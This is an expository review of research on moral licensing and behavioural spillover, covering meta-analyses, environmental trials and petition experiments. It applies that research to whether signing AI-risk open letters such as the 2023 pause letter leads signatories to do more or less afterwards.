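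The result closest to the teacher's situation comes from Ferguson and colleagues, who pooled 217 effects from 31,242 people and included conditions regardless of what the original researchers had predicted. They found reliable licensing when the second act was something bad, such as cheating, with an average effect of 0.25, but not when it was something good that people could do or decline. In foot-in-the-door experiments with requests to help others, the effect was in the opposite direction, at 0.44. Writing to a senator is something good that people can decline, so the laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect licensing there.

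### Progress or commitment

Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar reported in 2005 that the same step towards a goal can have opposite effects, depending on how people interpret it. People who see it as progress feel free to attend to something else, while those who see it as a sign of commitment tend to keep going. A man on a diet who has just been to the gym might think "I've earned a dessert" or "I'm serious about this". Blanken and colleagues left this work out of their average because it concerns self-control rather than morality, so the corrections for publication bias in licensing research don't apply to it.

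The dieter can weigh himself, but the teacher has no comparable way to see how much of the risk from AI remains. Her sense of progress may therefore come from whatever number the campaign shows her. A counter showing that the letter has 90% of its target signatures could make the problem seem nearly solved, even though only the signature drive is close to finished.

Researchers have also tested the distinction with moral goals. In an experiment by Mann and Kawakami, described by Blanken and colleagues, participants who were told they were close to their goal of treating black people as equals then sat farther from a black person than participants who were told they were not progressing. This fits the progress account, but the experiment compared encouragement with discouragement, and the discouraged participants may have sat closer to make up for a bad result.

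Conway and Peetz asked people to imagine either performing moral acts or having moral traits, then measured how much of a possible prize they would give to charity. The idea was that an act signals progress towards being a good person, while a trait reminds people of who they want to be. Blanken and colleagues list a licensing effect of 0.79 for acts and 0.00 for traits, from 65 people each. They class the comparison group as negative, meaning its members had bad behaviour in mind, so some of the 0.79 may reflect guilty people giving more. Across all 91 comparisons, Blanken and colleagues found no evidence that acts produce more licensing than traits.

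People may also arrive at the laboratory already committed. *The Role of Attitude Strength in Behavioral Spillover* describes two experiments, with 378 and 929 participants, in which people recalled a past act that had helped or harmed the environment or their health. Recalling the act made little difference, and participants mostly behaved in line with the attitudes they already held. If the teacher cares a great deal about AI, signing may influence what she does next less than her existing concern does.

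### What the first act cost

A token response costs little or nothing by definition, so research on the cost of good deeds is directly relevant. *Rationalizing Inconsistent Consumer Behavior* (Dreijerink, Handgraaf and Antonides, 2021) summarises experiments by Gneezy and colleagues (2012) in which people behaved more helpfully after a good deed that cost them money and less helpfully after one that was free. The explanation is that people see paying for a good deed as a sign of who they are, but mainly use a free one as an excuse.

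If that generalises, campaigns should worry more about one-click signatures than about donations. The same letter would also affect its signatories differently, because the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may have risked something at work, while the teacher gave up only a minute.

Other findings make it hard to attribute licensing only to how easy the first act is. In foot-in-the-door experiments, people usually become more helpful after a small initial request. Imagining a good deed takes almost no effort, yet Rotella and colleagues found about the same average licensing effect, before any correction, for imagined deeds (0.24) as for real ones (0.26). That comparison is crude, since the real deeds in laboratory experiments are mostly easy too. In environmental research, Dreijerink and colleagues could find no experiment that began with a difficult act, so the most important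 comparison, between easy and difficult first acts, had not been made.

Donnelly (2024), in the slide set *Moral Licensing*, lists cost and the progress–commitment distinction among the conditions that might determine whether a good act leads to licensing or consistency, and adds that researchers don't understand this well. Gneezy and colleagues' distinction also concerns only the cost to the giver, and a costly donation can still go to a group that achieves nothing.

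### Guilt and worry

Some researchers have measured guilt, which is usually the closest this work comes to measuring worry. In *Guilty pleasures*, Burger, Schuler and Eberling (2022) changed the order of survey questions so that some people thought about their flying habits before answering questions about meat. Those who hadn't taken a private flight in recent years felt less guilty about eating meat after this reminder. So thinking of one good act can relieve guilt about something else. But people can feel less guilty about climate change and still think it is just as dangerous.

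Truelove and colleagues also studied guilt in *Identity and Guilt as Mediators of Pro-environmental Spillover*. In their first experiment, 377 online workers either wrote about their green habits and were told they were very helpful to the environment, wrote about harmful habits and were told the opposite, or did neither. All were then asked to spend a minute alphabetising a mailing list for a climate group, and 34% agreed. Across this and a second experiment with 172 students, they found some evidence that reminders of green habits made people more helpful by strengthening their environmental identity and less helpful by reducing their guilt, with the two effects cancelling out.

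The guilt result is shaky because 76% of the online workers reported the lowest possible guilt, leaving almost no room for it to fall. Truelove and colleagues also found that students who helped with the mailing list felt more environmental guilt afterwards, which relief wouldn't predict, and that this guilt strengthened their intentions to save energy. The students chose whether to help, so the difference could reflect the kind of person who agrees. Still, a small act may sometimes remind people how much they have left undone.

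Asking people why they stopped probably won't reveal the cause. Dreijerink and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the Netherlands, who mostly seemed unaware of any link between one environmental act and the next. A better test would use the randomised design that Galizzi and Whitmarsh recommend and, between the first and second acts, ask about worry and the rival explanations. Some measurements would have to come from separate groups, because asking about the remaining danger could revive the worry.

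| Mechanism | Predicted next act after a cheap first one | Measurement that would tell it from the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry relief | Less action against the same risk, with no change elsewhere | How worried the person feels about that risk |
| Moral credit | Less good behaviour, or more bad behaviour, in any area of life | How moral the person feels, and whether they cheat on something unrelated |
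| Moral credentials | More willingness to do something doubtful in the same area | How bad the doubtful act now seems to the person |
| Perceived progress | Less effort towards the same goal | How much the person thinks remains to be done |
| Consistency and self-image | More action of the same kind, though a cheap act may have little effect | Whether the person now sees themselves as someone who acts on the issue |

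## Trials of environmental behaviour and their pooled results

Most laboratory experiments on licensing measure what people do minutes after a good deed, often in an unrelated area. Environmental researchers have tested whether people who take one action on a problem go on to take another on the same problem, which is closer to the Ohio teacher's case. Some of their trials ran for months in people's homes. Several measured support for a new law, which is what many campaigners on AI risk want from the public.

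### Why green habits that go together prove little

The randomised design that Galizzi and Whitmarsh recommend can detect spillover only if the encouragement changes the first behaviour, because spillover is an effect of that change. But the most commonly cited psychological evidence comes from surveys that ask people about many habits at once, rather than from trials.

Truelove and colleagues say that people in these surveys who recycle also tend to save energy and water, compost, and carry reusable bags. As with the flood surveys, this may be because people who were keener to begin with do more of everything. Sharpe, Perlaviciute and Steg (2021), in *Pro-environmental behaviour and support for environmental policy as expressions of pro-environmental motivation*, treat green behaviour and support for green laws as coming from the same motivation. If they are right, the two would be correlated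 even if neither affected the other.

Negative correlations are just as ambiguous. Truelove and colleagues cite research in which the people who were greenest at home were often the most likely to choose carbon-intensive travel on holiday. They may have felt that recycling justified a flight, or they may have been richer than average.

Following the same people over time still doesn't establish whether one behaviour causes another. In a three-wave Danish survey, people who recycled more at first went on to buy more organic food, but people who bought more organic food went on to recycle less. If both links were causal, recycling would lead people to buy organic food, which would then lead them to recycle less. It is at least as plausible that some people's circumstances changed, for example because they moved to a city flat near good shops but with no room for separate bins.

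Weber's survey of Illinois farmers has the same weakness. Truelove and colleagues add that farmers who had already changed how they produced or priced their crops were less supportive of government action on climate change. Acting for themselves may have reduced their demand for policy, but farmers who distrust the government might also prefer to adapt on their own. Ciocirlan (2025) meta-analysed the relationships between green behaviours and lists predicting spillover as a possible use of the analysis. Researchers can use such correlations to decide where to look for spillover, but they would still need trials to find it.

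Even trials can be hard to interpret. In one, residents of an apartment building got feedback on their water use and those in an identical building did not. The residents who got feedback used less water but more energy. Truelove and colleagues object that the difference in energy use was significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction and so needs less evidence. The difference also seemed to come from only one of six weeks. Guo, Zhu and Wu (2025), in *The leverage role of feedback framing in promoting the spillover effect*, cite research in which other water campaigns also reduced electricity use.

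### When the first act should help or hurt

Truelove and colleagues tried to explain these contradictions by asking why people take the first action. They predicted that people who act to relieve fear or guilt will do less afterwards, as in Weber's account of single-action bias, while people who act because of a role or identity will do more, because each act strengthens the role. The Ohio teacher might have signed the AI letter because a video frightened her, or because she thinks teachers should speak up for their pupils. The framework predicts that she is more likely to call her senator if she signed as a teacher than if she signed out of fear.

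When people weigh costs and benefits, the framework predicts no consistent effect. Truelove and colleagues give the example of carpooling, which can save time and money. Someone who used to leave a slow computer on overnight might start switching it off because they now have time to restart it each morning. Someone who used to switch theirs off to save money might stop after saving enough on fuel. Across many people, these effects should roughly cancel out.

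The framework is plausible but hard to test, because people usually decide in two or three of these ways at once. The teacher, for example, may have been frightened and also thinking of her pupils.

Truelove and colleagues also warn against judging a campaign by its spillover alone. In one green electricity programme, households that bought the minimum monthly block of 150 kilowatt-hours used about 35 more a month than before. Even if buying green power caused the whole increase, each household still cut conventional generation by about 115 kilowatt-hours a month. Households that bought more than the minimum didn't significantly change their use. The same calculation is harder for an AI letter, because signatures and calls to senators have no common unit.

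### Averages over many trials

Maki and colleagues pooled 77 effects from 22 studies. Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, updated this work with 38 studies and 26,613 people, combining 183 separate results into 63 so that no trial counted too often. Both groups required evidence that the first behaviour had changed, although Geiger and colleagues also accepted experiments that reminded people of past behaviour. These are the average effects, with 95% intervals where available:

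| Later outcome | Maki and colleagues | Geiger and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentions | 0.17 (0.05 to 0.29) | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) |
| Behaviour | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) | 0.01 (−0.13 to 0.16) |
| Support for policies | −0.01 | no separate estimate |

Both meta-analyses found a small positive average effect on intentions and almost none on behaviour. The −0.03 effect on behaviour is statistically significant but tiny. If that estimate is exactly right, a random person from the encouraged group would do more of the second behaviour than a random person from the control group about 49% of the time.

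Geiger and colleagues used Bayesian statistics, which can measure evidence for no effect as well as for an effect. Starting from even odds, they arrived at a 94% probability of no average spillover on behaviour and a 70% probability of none on intentions. These figures depend on how large they assumed spillover would be if it existed. They assumed its average could easily be as large as a whole standard deviation, and results near zero are strong evidence against effects that large. If they had assumed that the average was typically within about 0.2 standard deviations of zero, the odds in favour of no effect on behaviour would have been about 3 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

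Of the 110 separate results on behaviour, 91 were people's own reports of what they did. Most of the trials were small, and Geiger and colleagues calculate that the typical result on intentions came from a trial with only a 12.7% chance of detecting the average effect. Their figure for behaviour, 5.0%, is uninformative because it assumes a true effect of 0.01, and a test at the 5% level gives a significant result 5% of the time even when there is no effect.

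Support for policies is the outcome most relevant to AI, but it has the least pooled evidence. Maki and colleagues' average of −0.01 for policy support probably rests on about 17 results, since Geiger and colleagues count 60 of the 77 as intentions or behaviour. An average from so few results is compatible with particular laws gaining or losing support, so the individual experiments matter more here.

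### From personal acts to support for laws

The best-known experiment took place in Japan, where a campaign had urged people to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, gave some survey respondents a checklist and asked them to tick the energy-saving actions they had taken. These respondents were less likely than those who hadn't filled in the checklist to support a higher carbon tax. Werfel attributes the difference to perceived progress.

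The experiment reported in Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* varied whether people had just been thinking about their energy savings, not how much they saved, so it measured the effect of a reminder. The article, however, presented the result as showing that people who save energy at home turn against larger national measures. The equivalent for AI would be a poll that asks people which petitions they have signed and then asks about a new law. Someone who signed a petition months ago and has forgotten about it might react differently.

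In experiments with imagined scenarios about recycling unused belongings, Guo and colleagues found that feedback about the harm recycling had prevented encouraged further good acts more than feedback about its benefits did, but only when the recycling drive was still far from its goal.

In 2016, Truelove and other researchers studied recycling. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, Democrats who recycled came to see themselves as less environmentally minded, which made them less likely to support a green fund. Under the 2014 framework, one would expect the opposite, since a green act should strengthen a green identity. Perhaps recycling is so easy that committed environmentalists don't see it as evidence of their commitment. Whatever the reason, an explanation based on self-image doesn't involve worry relief. Testing political groups separately also increases the chance of finding an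 effect by luck, so the result needs repeating.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, investigated when reminding people of their energy-saving habits reduces their support for a law. (Weber also proposed single-action bias.) They recruited online workers in the eastern and midwestern United States and randomly divided them into three groups. One group ticked off their energy-saving habits on a list of 13. Another did the same and then wrote a sentence or two about how these habits related to their values. The control group did neither.

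Everyone then rated a carbon tax of $50 a ton in their own state. Half read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, and half read that polluting industries would pay. After exclusions, this experiment had 3,182 participants. Another experiment, with 1,599 participants, used only the version in which individuals pay. Its writing task also covered people's identity and their views on how people in society should be, and participants were asked for motives other than saving money.

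| Experiment | Task before rating the tax | Who pays | Effect on support (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Checklist | Individuals | −0.16 |
| First | Checklist | Industry | −0.04 |
| First | Checklist and writing | Individuals | 0.06 |
| Second | Checklist | Individuals | −0.09 |
| Second | Checklist and longer writing | Individuals | 0.17 |

Only −0.16 and 0.17 are statistically significant. Sparkman and colleagues print the 0.06 as −0.06, but their test statistics fit only a positive effect. In the second experiment, 49.8% of the control group supported the tax, compared with 45% after the checklist alone and 57% after the longer writing task. Pooling the two experiments, Sparkman and colleagues estimate that the checklist alone reduced support for the individually paid tax by 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

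They conclude that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy, and only when people see the policy as a personal cost. The evidence for that condition is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The checklist's effects on the two versions of the tax, −0.16 and −0.04, differ by 0.12, and with about 530 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The description of the tax had a much larger effect than the checklist. In the control groups, support was almost one standard deviation higher when industry paid.

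The checklist also made people more likely to say that higher costs felt unfair because they already did a lot. This differs from worry relief, because people can be as worried as ever about climate change and still think it is someone else's turn to pay. More than 85% of participants in the first experiment said that both lifestyle and policy changes were necessary, and the checklist didn't change this.

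If unfairness is the main reason, support for AI laws should be fairly safe, since companies would bear most of the direct costs. Having already signed a letter gives the teacher no reason to think that mandatory safety tests for AI developers are unfair to her. For campaigns that ask for personal sacrifices, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting each act as a step toward a higher goal in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*. The writing tasks did something similar by linking everyday habits to people's values.

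*Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, from the Institute for Public Relations, describes three American surveys from 2021 and 2022, with 5,935 participants in total, that also found little harm. Reminding people of their past green acts made them feel more strongly that they had already done enough, but it also strengthened their environmental identity. The reminders didn't reduce willingness to take collective action. They increased support for a carbon tax on companies and had no effect on support for one on individuals.

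In New Zealand, Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2021) surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties for *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, this information lowered support for climate policy in agriculture and was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy. The owners hadn't done anything new, so the message itself caused the drop.

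Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, recruited 125 people through community organisations and invited a randomly chosen group of them to adopt a green behaviour of their choice for three weeks. The rest were not invited to do so. Adopting a behaviour made people more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but it had little direct effect on their support for policies to reduce emissions.

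This is the closest of these experiments to the teacher's situation, and its result is the opposite of what single-action bias predicts, but the evidence is weak. A trial with about 60 people in each group would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations. Lacasse also reports at least five outcomes, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

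### Recent field trials

Arias and Trujillo (2025), in *Behavioral spillover between the use of reusable shopping bags and recycling*, tried to produce positive spillover. They encouraged students and staff from two business schools in Bogotá, Colombia, to use reusable shopping bags, and tested whether this increased recycling, which people find harder. To connect the two acts, they chose the shared goal of keeping waste out of landfills, streets and the sea. Recycling increased at home but not elsewhere. The effect was stronger among people who found recycling difficult, although Arias and Trujillo had predicted the opposite.

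The researchers selected people who thought the goal was important but didn't often recycle or use reusable bags, because such people were especially likely to respond. Only 65 of the 191 people who answered the screening questionnaire were eligible. Even if all 65 took part in two equal groups, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. It also relied on participants' own online reports of their behaviour.

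*Facilitating Positive Spillover Effects* describes an eight-month programme in which a retailer gave 100 households in Britain and Ireland £300 vouchers for sustainable products and invited them to workshops. Participants reported larger increases in green behaviour than a comparison group, even for some behaviours the programme hadn't targeted. Geiger and colleagues list this as an effect of 0.79, the largest positive effect on behaviour in their collection. But the retailer had looked for customers who seemed interested in changing their lifestyles, while a market research company recruited the comparison group, so participants might have changed more even without the vouchers.

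A trial in Norway compared opinions with recorded behaviour. Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 vegetable and potato farmers about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, partly to protect the soil. Some farmers watched a video presenting cover crops as a way to adapt to climate change, others watched one presenting them as a way to limit it, and a control group saw no video.

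The adaptation video increased farmers' support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, although single-action bias is one reason to fear that farmers who think about adapting will care less about cutting emissions. But records of subsidy applications later that year showed that neither video had made farmers more likely to plant cover crops, so the survey alone would have made the adaptation video look more successful than it was. The farmers only watched a video, so the trial can't show what would happen after they had adapted.

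### What an average near zero can hide

Geiger and colleagues' results suggest that the average is near zero because first acts often have effects in both directions, not because they rarely matter. They estimate that the true effect varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the effects on behaviour follow a bell curve around 0.01, about 28% of trials have a true effect below −0.2 and about 30% above 0.2. Of the 183 separate results, 18 were significantly negative and 17 significantly positive, while chance alone would produce about nine in total.

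Some of this variation probably comes from unreliable studies. One experiment in the collection gave effects of 1.83 and 2.76 on students' intentions, with fewer than 90 people in each comparison, and effects that large are rarely believable in this field. The 2.76 also helps explain the unexpected average spillover of 0.39 for campaigns that appealed both to doing the right thing and to self-interest, because it is one of only six effects in that average.

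Other differences look more like real patterns. Trials that gave people a reason for the first act had an average effect of 0.11 on later behaviour, compared with −0.10 for trials that gave none. For intentions and behaviour together, the average effect was 0.15 for appeals to doing the right thing and −0.08 for appeals to personal gain. These results roughly fit Truelove and colleagues' framework, but the trials also differed in other ways. None of these comparisons separates people who acted out of fear from people who acted out of duty.

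Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single trial. Suppose that signing an AI letter leads half of the signatories to do 0.3 standard deviations more afterwards and the other half 0.3 less. The average effect would be zero, and people's later activity would vary only about 4% more than without the letter, a difference most trials would miss. To identify the two halves, researchers would need to measure beforehand whatever separates them, such as whether people are frightened or feel a duty to act. One person may also feel both effects, as in the American surveys where a reminder strengthened people's environmental identity and their sense of having done enough.

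Timing also makes the averages harder to interpret. In the American checklist experiments, people rated the tax right after the task. When trials measured spillover more than once, Geiger and colleagues used only the first measurement after the intervention, so their averages can't show whether effects grow or fade. Relief from worry may be strongest just after the act and disappear with the next piece of bad news, while a change in identity could take months to affect behaviour. When Wales introduced a charge for plastic bags, for example, people's environmental identity became stronger than in England, which had no charge at the time, but they didn't do more for the environment in other ways. The researchers thought that changes in behaviour might come later. After England introduced its own charge, support for other measures against plastic waste rose (Jones, Whitmarsh and colleagues,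 2019, in *Methodological, Theoretical and Applied Advances in Behavioral Spillover*). A letter about AI might lead supporters to make fewer phone calls for a campaign this week but bring in new volunteers next year, and a trial that ended after a few weeks would record only the drop in calls.

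## Signing petitions and open letters

The environmental trials mostly began with habits such as recycling or saving electricity. Psychologists have also run experiments on acts much closer to the Ohio teacher's, such as signing a petition, accepting a badge or posting a supportive comment. Someone then asks the participants for money or time. In the earliest of these experiments, signing a petition made people more helpful.

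### A petition and a lawn sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They phoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list the products they used. Of the women who had not been called before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those the researchers had already asked a few questions about soap.

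In a second experiment, the researchers went door to door with a small request. About two weeks later, a different person asked each householder to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn.

| Earlier small request | People | Agreed to the lawn sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 17% |
| Display a tiny sign about safe driving | 25 | 76% |
| Display a tiny sign about keeping California beautiful | 21 | 48% |
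| Sign a petition about safe driving | 23 | 48% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 19 | 47% |

A petition on a different issue worked as well as one on the same issue. But the last row represents nine people out of 19, compared with four out of 24 in the first row, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) cites a review by Jerry Burger, who concluded that the foot-in-the-door effect is real but that researchers have often failed to reproduce it and have sometimes found the reverse.

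Freedman and Fraser measured whether people agreed to a stranger's request at their door. Nobody asked the teacher to call her senator, so she would have had to click on "What to do next" and choose an action herself. Signing might have made her more likely to agree if a campaigner had phoned two weeks later, but since nobody phoned, it could still be the last thing she did about AI risk.

### Whether anyone is watching

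"Slacktivism" is a dismissive name for low-effort support that achieves little. In *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza argued that its effect depends on who sees it. Before Canada's Remembrance Day, they gave some passers-by a poppy to wear, others a poppy in an envelope, and the rest nothing. Someone farther along then asked them to donate to veterans. People with a poppy in an envelope gave about 86 cents on average, people wearing one gave about 34 cents, and people without one gave about 15 cents.

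Kristofferson and colleagues argue that wearing the poppy satisfies a wish to look good, while accepting one privately makes people think about what they value. However, people who wore the poppy gave less only when compared with people who had one in an envelope. Moussaoui and colleagues point out that in two of the experiments, including this one, people who had shown token support didn't help significantly less than people who had done nothing. A veterans' charity choosing between public poppies and none would therefore have no reason to drop them.

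Lane and Dal Cin expected a similar pattern when they asked young adults to share a video about a social cause, either publicly or anonymously. Instead, public sharing made participants more willing to volunteer than anonymous sharing did, but only if they rarely used social media for causes. The University of Michigan's *Study challenges 'slacktivism' among young adults* presents this as evidence against the idea that people share videos to excuse themselves from harder work. But the experiment compared two kinds of sharing, so it has the same limitation as the poppy comparison.

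### Petitions followed by donations

Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, used real petitions for and against a ban on assault rifles, which appeared on the White House website after a gunman attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012. They showed 759 online workers the petition that matched their views and invited 529 of them to sign. The other 230 only read it. They then told all the workers that one in ten would win $5, and had them choose how much of it to donate if they won. Half could donate to a lobbying group on their side of the gun debate, and the other half to a children's reading charity.

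Of those who signed, 62.9% gave to the lobbying group, compared with 46.5% of those who had only read the petition. People chose whether to sign, and the second group includes people who would have refused, so the gap may partly reflect who signed rather than a foot-in-the-door effect. Lee and Hsieh adjusted for differences such as past giving and strength of opinion, and still found that signers had nearly twice the odds of donating. They also adjusted for how much people liked the charity, but they asked about that only after the donation, and giving might have changed people's answers.

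The fairest comparison is between everyone invited to sign and everyone not invited, because only the invitation was random. Lee and Hsieh report one such result, a rise in the average gift from $0.98 to $1.25 across both charities. Their other figures imply the rest:

| Group | Gave to the lobbying group | Average gift | Gave to the reading charity | Average gift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
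| Not invited to sign | 46.5% | $0.78 | 58.6% | $1.17 |
| Invited to sign | 55.3% | $1.07 | 60.1% | $1.42 |
| – signed | 62.9% | $1.20 | 63.5% | $1.43 |
| – did not sign | 41.7% | $0.84 | 54.8% | $1.41 |

The invitation to sign raised the share of people who gave to the lobbying group by about nine percentage points, though a difference at least that large would occur by chance alone about one time in nine. It raised the average gift by about the same amount for both charities. Lee and Hsieh concluded that people act consistently when the second cause matches the first and try to balance their good and bad deeds when it doesn't. The randomized comparison gives little support to that distinction, but it does suggest that inviting people to sign did not reduce giving.

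Signers also said they were more likely to sign other petitions and to write to the government, but no more likely to take eight other actions, such as protesting or volunteering. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants the teacher to contact her senator, but these are only stated intentions, and again the signers had chosen to sign.

A trial in Singapore found the opposite. *Signing online petitions dampens donations* (2024), a summary from Nanyang Technological University, reports that researchers paid 190 students S$10 each and asked them to rank three causes: elderly care, mental health and plastic waste. They randomly invited some of the students to sign a petition for their favourite cause, then asked everyone how much of the S$10 they would give to it. Students who signed were half as likely to donate. If this means half the odds, as it often does in such analyses, the share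 of students donating might have fallen from 80% to 67%, for example.

The match between causes can't explain the disagreement, because the Singapore petition and donation served the same cause. Having an audience doesn't explain it either. Donations fell more among students who signed privately than among those who signed publicly, whereas Kristofferson and colleagues found that private support led to larger gifts. Among the students who signed publicly, those who thought they had made a poor impression were less likely to donate. If people stopped because looking good had satisfied them, those students should have been more likely to donate.

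The cost of the donation may matter. Lee and Hsieh's participants were giving away a one-in-ten chance of $5, worth 50 cents on average, and Lee and Hsieh suggest that this was too little for anyone to want an excuse not to give. The Singapore students were giving up money they had earned. But the lawn sign in Palo Alto was a much bigger imposition than either donation, and signing the petition made people more willing to accept it.

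### Feeling that one has done one's part

Schumann and Klein (2015), in *Substitute or stepping stone?*, also found that a low-effort act reduced willingness to help further. They told Belgian students that they had been matched with an environmental group and showed them a fake website for the group. Some students had to write a comment supporting the group. All the students then rated their willingness to represent it at a panel discussion about a planned highway.

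On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had written a comment averaged 4.1, compared with 4.8 for the rest. In a second experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 4.3. Both differences are about half a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. The experiments began with 76 and 59 students. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, two experiments of this size would both detect it only about a quarter of the time.

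In the first experiment, students who had commented felt less responsible for supporting the group offline. In the second, they thought it less important to contribute to the group's success, but they didn't feel significantly more confident or needed. Schumann and Klein conclude that the students saw the comment as a real contribution and felt they had done their share. This explanation is closer to perceived progress than to relief from worry, and the researchers didn't measure worry.

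Commenting may also be a poor substitute for signing a petition. When Schumann and Klein asked 620 Greenpeace supporters about their online activity, signing petitions formed a separate cluster from liking and commenting. Petitions are partly a lobbying tool, so someone who signs one has better reason to think they have contributed something than someone who comments.

Moussaoui and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on people's motives. They had participants read about someone either helping an old person or trying to impress an interviewer, then invited some of them to support blood donation. In the first experiment, with 184 people on a Swiss campus, participants showed support by accepting a badge. Accepting it roughly quadrupled the odds of volunteering for a campaign among those who had read about helping, but made no clear difference among those who had read about the interview.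 Most people who took a badge never wore it, so agreeing to wear it was their only act of support.

In the next two experiments, participants wrote a slogan instead. The second experiment found no effect on intentions to give blood. In the third, among people who had read about the interview, those who wrote a slogan were less likely to report giving blood at a campus drive, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a negligible effect. Averaged over all three experiments, the effect was 0.31 with the helping story and −0.26 with the interview story, and neither differed reliably from zero. The stories also may not have changed people's motives much. In the second experiment, those who had read about the interview scored slightly lower on wanting to make a good impression.

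Whether people were free to refuse the first request fits the results somewhat better than audience, matching causes or motives. According to commitment theory, which predicts the foot-in-the-door effect, a small act commits people only if they feel they chose it. The householders in Palo Alto, Lee and Hsieh's participants and the students offered a badge could all refuse, and later help mostly held steady or rose. Schumann and Klein's students and the slogan writers had to do the task, and later help held steady or fell. The Singapore trial may be an exception, since its researchers invited students to sign. A pattern found after the fact in a few small experiments could also easily be due to chance. If it is real, open letters may be less likely to reduce later help, because signing is voluntary.

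### Three letters about AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Some early signatures were fake, so the institute had to start verifying signatures.

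No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. That April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also said the letter lacked technical nuance. Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he had never expected the companies to stop. He considered the letter a success because it had helped bring the issue into politics.

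The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and other public figures signed it initially, and others joined later. The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, as well as Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

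The statement included no specific requests, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September. At a British summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. It's unclear how much of this the statement caused, because ChatGPT had already put AI on most governments' agendas.

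The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asked for much more, a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The signatories included Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind weren't among the first signatories. The statement drew far more signatures than the pause letter, but no government has imposed the ban. Campaigners were still collecting signatures for other AI statements a year later.

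### Prominent signatories

The teacher's signature only added one to a total, but when Hinton signs, readers learn that someone who helped invent the technology thinks it might be extremely dangerous, and some of them may act on that. Even if Hinton had done nothing else afterwards, his signature could have increased total action. Experiments on the people who sign can't detect this effect because it happens to other people.

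Some prominent signatories also did a great deal afterwards. Bengio signed all three letters, led an international scientific report on AI safety, and in 2025 founded a nonprofit to develop safer AI. This doesn't show that signing encouraged him, since someone willing to found an organisation would probably have signed anyway.

Critics are most suspicious of executives who sign and keep building AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and their companies continued to release more capable models. Signing might have given them moral credentials, letting them feel, or appear, responsible while they continued as before. But the statement didn't ask them to stop. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat in early 2015 and helped found OpenAI later that year, so he was both warning about AI and building it long before he signed. Blaming the signature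 would require a reason to think he would have built less without it.

Musk signed a letter that asked for a pause, then announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Signing can't have led him to start the company, because he had registered it about two weeks before the letter came out. Its first model, Grok, was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own measurements, so it was arguably outside what the letter sought to pause. Musk said at the launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. Someone with that view might sign and build for consistent reasons, and might also find the argument convenient.

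Executives' signatures are also harder for the public to interpret than Hinton's. A reader might conclude that the danger is serious because the people building the technology admit it, or that it isn't too serious because they keep building it.

### What signatories do next

No published study has followed the signatories of an AI letter to see whether they later donated, volunteered or contacted a legislator. In 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories of the pause letter and found that many hadn't expected a pause and had signed to draw attention to AI or encourage regulation. The interviews help explain why experts signed, but not what they did afterwards or how the public behaved.

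The best records of what token supporters do come from an older campaign, Save Darfur. Jens Meierhenrich, Kevin Lewis and Kurt Gray analysed donations and recruitment among nearly 1.2 million members of its Facebook group from May 2007 to January 2010, as Science News reported in *Online causes may attract more clicks than commitments*. About 99.8% of the members never donated through the group, and about 72% never recruited anyone.

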